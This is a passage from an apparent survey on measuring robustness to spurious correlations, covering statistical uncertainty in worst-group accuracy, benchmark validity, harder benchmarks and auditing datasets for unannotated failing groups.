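Suppose a new method raises accuracy on the 642 waterbirds on land from 86% to 88%, a gain of 13 images. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new method classifies correctly, and $c$ the number that only the old method does. If $b=19$ and $c=6$, the gain is 2.0 ± 1.5 points (95% interval), which chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain. If $b=53$ and $c=40$, the gain is 2.0 ± 2.9 points and could easily be chance. The two group accuracies are not enough to calculate these intervals,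 so papers need to include the individual predictions or at least $b$ and $c$.

### Why the minimum tends to be too low

WGA is the minimum of several estimates, and each has its own error. The measured minimum can't exceed the estimate for the group that is truly worst, and it is lower whenever another group happens to score below that. On average, therefore,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_g\hat p_g\Big]\le\min_g\mathbb E[\hat p_g].$$

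If a classifier's true accuracy is 86% on each of four groups of 180 images, its expected measured WGA is about 83.3%. With 16 such groups, it is about 81.4%. A benchmark with many small groups therefore gives lower scores even when the classifier is equally accurate on every group.

The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy is negligible when one group is far behind the others. In Kumar's ERM network, the worst group had 57.3% accuracy and the next 77.8%. After retraining, the two lowest accuracies were 80.8% and 81.0%. If both groups had a true accuracy of 81%, the lower of the two measured accuracies would be 0.7 points below that on average. Comparisons with ERM therefore slightly understate the gain from a method that brings the groups close together.

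The order of averaging also affects the reported worst-group accuracy. Suppose two groups score 80% and 90% in one run and 90% and 80% in another. The worst-group accuracy is 80% in both runs, so its mean is 80%. Averaging each group's accuracy over the runs first and then taking the minimum gives 85%.

### What repeated seeds settle

Training the same configuration with several random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance in training, such as the order of the examples. Three runs give only a rough estimate. If their standard deviation is $s$, the 95% interval for the mean is $\pm4.30\,s/\sqrt3$, or about $\pm2.5\,s$. For the ERM result of 69.1% ± 4.7 that Gourabathina and colleagues list for Waterbirds, that interval is about 57% to 81%. Chance in training could account for much of the spread of baselines at the start of this section. On the GRACE heart registry, MARLA's 94.2%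 ± 1.6 is 0.9 points above ERM's 93.3% ± 0.7, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.0 points.

More seeds narrow this interval but do not remove the test set's sampling error, because every run uses the same 180 blond men. If these men happen to be unusually easy to classify, the average over 100 runs will still be too high. Sohoni and colleagues report 95% intervals computed from ten runs, or five on CelebA. Those intervals cover variation between runs but not the sampling error of the test set. They are also somewhat narrow, because they use a multiplier of 1.96, while the correct value for five runs is 2.78.

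The variation across seeds also leaves out luck in choosing the hyperparameters. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) follows a common procedure, in which researchers pick the hyperparameters with the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA) and then train with three seeds. Measuring this luck would require repeating the whole search.

In Kumar's experiment, the network retrained on inferred groups scored 5.0 points below the one retrained on true groups. Sampling error in the test images puts an interval of about ±4.1 points around that difference if the two networks' errors are independent. If each result also varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval would be ±6.9 points, so it is unclear how much the mistakes in the inferred groups lowered accuracy. The 23.5-point gain over ERM is far larger than either interval.

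### Whether the benchmark measures the right thing

A statistically reliable gain can come from a benchmark that has little to do with shortcuts. Bell and colleagues compared results that Yang and colleagues had published for many methods and found that benchmarks often rank methods differently. Waterbirds scores correlated only mildly with CelebA scores and negatively with NICO++ scores. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

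They propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

1. ERM must fail, meaning that its accuracy differs between groups. The measure is the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
2. Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
3. The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks about which methods are better, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

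The third requirement needs a measure of similarity, for which Bell and colleagues use the statistic $K$ introduced above. Unlike mutual information, it also reflects how easily the model can learn the shortcut and the intended task. With $M_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ for the ERM model and $M_{\mathrm{RW}}$ for the one reweighted by group size, it is

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}},M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}},M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}.$$

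$X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}$ and $Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. The published values appear to be averages per example, since they are so small. If so, $K=1.32$ for Waterbirds means reweighting multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by $e^{1.32}=3.7$.

In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the background matched the label more often or when noise obscured the bird, and fell when noise obscured the background. Computing $K$ with Group DRO instead of the reweighted model gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97).

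To measure agreement, Bell and colleagues pair each benchmark with every other one. They plot the correlation between the methods' scores on the two benchmarks against the difference in $K$ and fit a line. The agreement score is how steeply the correlation falls as the difference grows. Citybirds, in the table below, is their version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Agreement score |
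|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, unsurprisingly, because the version Bell and colleagues used has no attribute labels and its groups are simply the classes. MultiNLI meets the first two but lacks agreement. The MultiNLI verdict is less certain because $K$ depends on the model. Bell and colleagues warn against comparing $K$ values from image networks with those from text networks, and most of the benchmarks MultiNLI can be compared with consist of images. They also set no numerical thresholds, so passing MetaShift and failing ImageNetBG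 on the spread between methods is partly a matter of judgement.

The rankings are not very stable. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods on Waterbirds, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, did best, whereas DFR had come first in earlier results that used the same software library. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender label can reinforce harmful views.

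They advise computing $K$ for one's own dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and using the method that does best there. They tested this rule on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem, and count it as the best on five, including one tie. On average, it scored only about 0.3 points more than Group DRO, the best method over all benchmarks. It averaged 0.5 points less than resampling, the best method over the valid benchmarks, mainly because it lost 7.7 points on MetaShift. These results therefore support avoiding invalid benchmarks more than they support matching $K$.

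The advice is also hard to follow without annotations, because computing $K$ requires group labels to train the reweighted model and to identify the worst test group. Random errors in the attribute labels made $K$ less able to detect the shortcut. Inferring groups from the ERM model's mistakes could make $K$ too high, because that model does badly on those groups by construction. The compared methods also had group labels throughout, so their ranking may not hold without them.

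### Newer and harder benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks above have few groups and a shortcut that networks learn early. Joshi and colleagues introduced two four-class datasets, SpuCoAnimals with eight groups and SpuCoSun with 16. Averaged over methods, the gap between average accuracy and WGA was at most 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, nearly 10 on datasets with eight groups, and 18 on SpuCoSun.

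SpuCoSun also has a version whose shortcut is easier to learn. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on both versions, with settings chosen on annotated validation data. SPARE infers groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training.

| Method | Shortcut learned early | Shortcut learned later |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
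| Balancing the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that methods which infer groups perform poorly on shortcuts that take longer to learn. The results for JTT and SPARE support this, since both matched or nearly matched group balancing on the first version and fell well behind it on the second. EIIL did not get worse, but it did not show the improvement that came from balancing the true groups.

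Spawrious, another newer benchmark, has six subsets of varying difficulty. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ERM's WGA ranges from 50.7% to 78.4% across them, so a claimed gain on Spawrious is hard to interpret unless the paper names the subset.

### Searching for failing groups nobody annotated

Every score so far measures performance on groups that someone chose to annotate. An auditor can look for other groups, first in the dataset and then in the classifier's errors.

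*Data AUDIT* (2023) describes a way to screen a medical dataset before training. The method ranks recorded attributes by utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and by detectability, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute needs both to act as a shortcut. For example, the year an image was taken may be related to the diagnosis, but a network can't use the year if it can't be inferred from the image.

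*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the method, now called G-AUDIT, to other kinds of data. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, the riskiest attributes in a set of medical images were image height, image width and year of collection. In a set of health records, clinical specialty carried more risk than sex or race for several tasks. An audit limited to demographic groups would have missed the image attributes and clinical specialty. The article also describes a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate clinicians' pen marks with malignant lesions and gave 40% more false positives when marks were present.

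Such a screen covers only recorded attributes. It can also rank an important attribute low when the groups differ in size or difficulty but there is no shortcut. In CheXpert, race and gender carry almost no information about the label, yet ERM's worst-group accuracy is 41.7%.

Searching the classifier's errors needs class labels but no recorded attributes:

1. Classify held-out examples that the network has not trained on.
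2. Within each class, collect the mistakes or cluster the network's features, as the detection methods above do.
3. Inspect the results and describe what the examples have in common, such as a ruler beside the lesion.
4. Gather new examples that fit the description, including ones the network gets right, and measure accuracy on them.

Rare groups are easier to find by searching an error set, such as JTT's, than by searching random training images. A random sample of 100 Waterbirds training images has a 31% chance of containing no waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land make up 19% of JTT's error set, so a random sample of 20 images from that set has about a 1% chance of containing none.

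The last step is necessary because a search over many candidates will find low accuracies by chance. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on every group, and an auditor checks 50 random subsets of 100 examples each. The lowest accuracy among them will be about 83% on average. On new examples from that same subset, the network's accuracy would return to about 90%.

A genuine cluster of errors may also come from wrong labels. For example, an auditor of Waterbirds might conclude that the network fails on meadowlarks when the meadowlarks are mislabeled.

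The choice of score can lead an auditor to the wrong group. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) ranks groups by an information-based score instead of accuracy. On Waterbirds, the group ranked weakest was landbirds on land, which the network classified with 97.3% accuracy, while its accuracy on waterbirds on land was 56.5%. On CivilComments, the group ranked weakest was non-toxic comments that mention Muslims (60.1% accuracy), but accuracy was lowest on non-toxic comments that mention Black people (44.0%).

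Automated searches also work least well on very small groups, where they matter most. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* showed that SpRAy had difficulty with such groups.

Searching a dataset cannot reveal a classifier's failures on people who are missing from it. If a random sample of 1,000 patients contains nobody from a group, the group could still make up to 0.3% of the population (the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$). This limit does not hold if the data come from clinics that rarely see the group. Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026) reports on a study that found considerable gaps in dermatological image databases. An auditor has to find such gaps by comparing the database with the patients the classifier will serve, and then collect the missing images.
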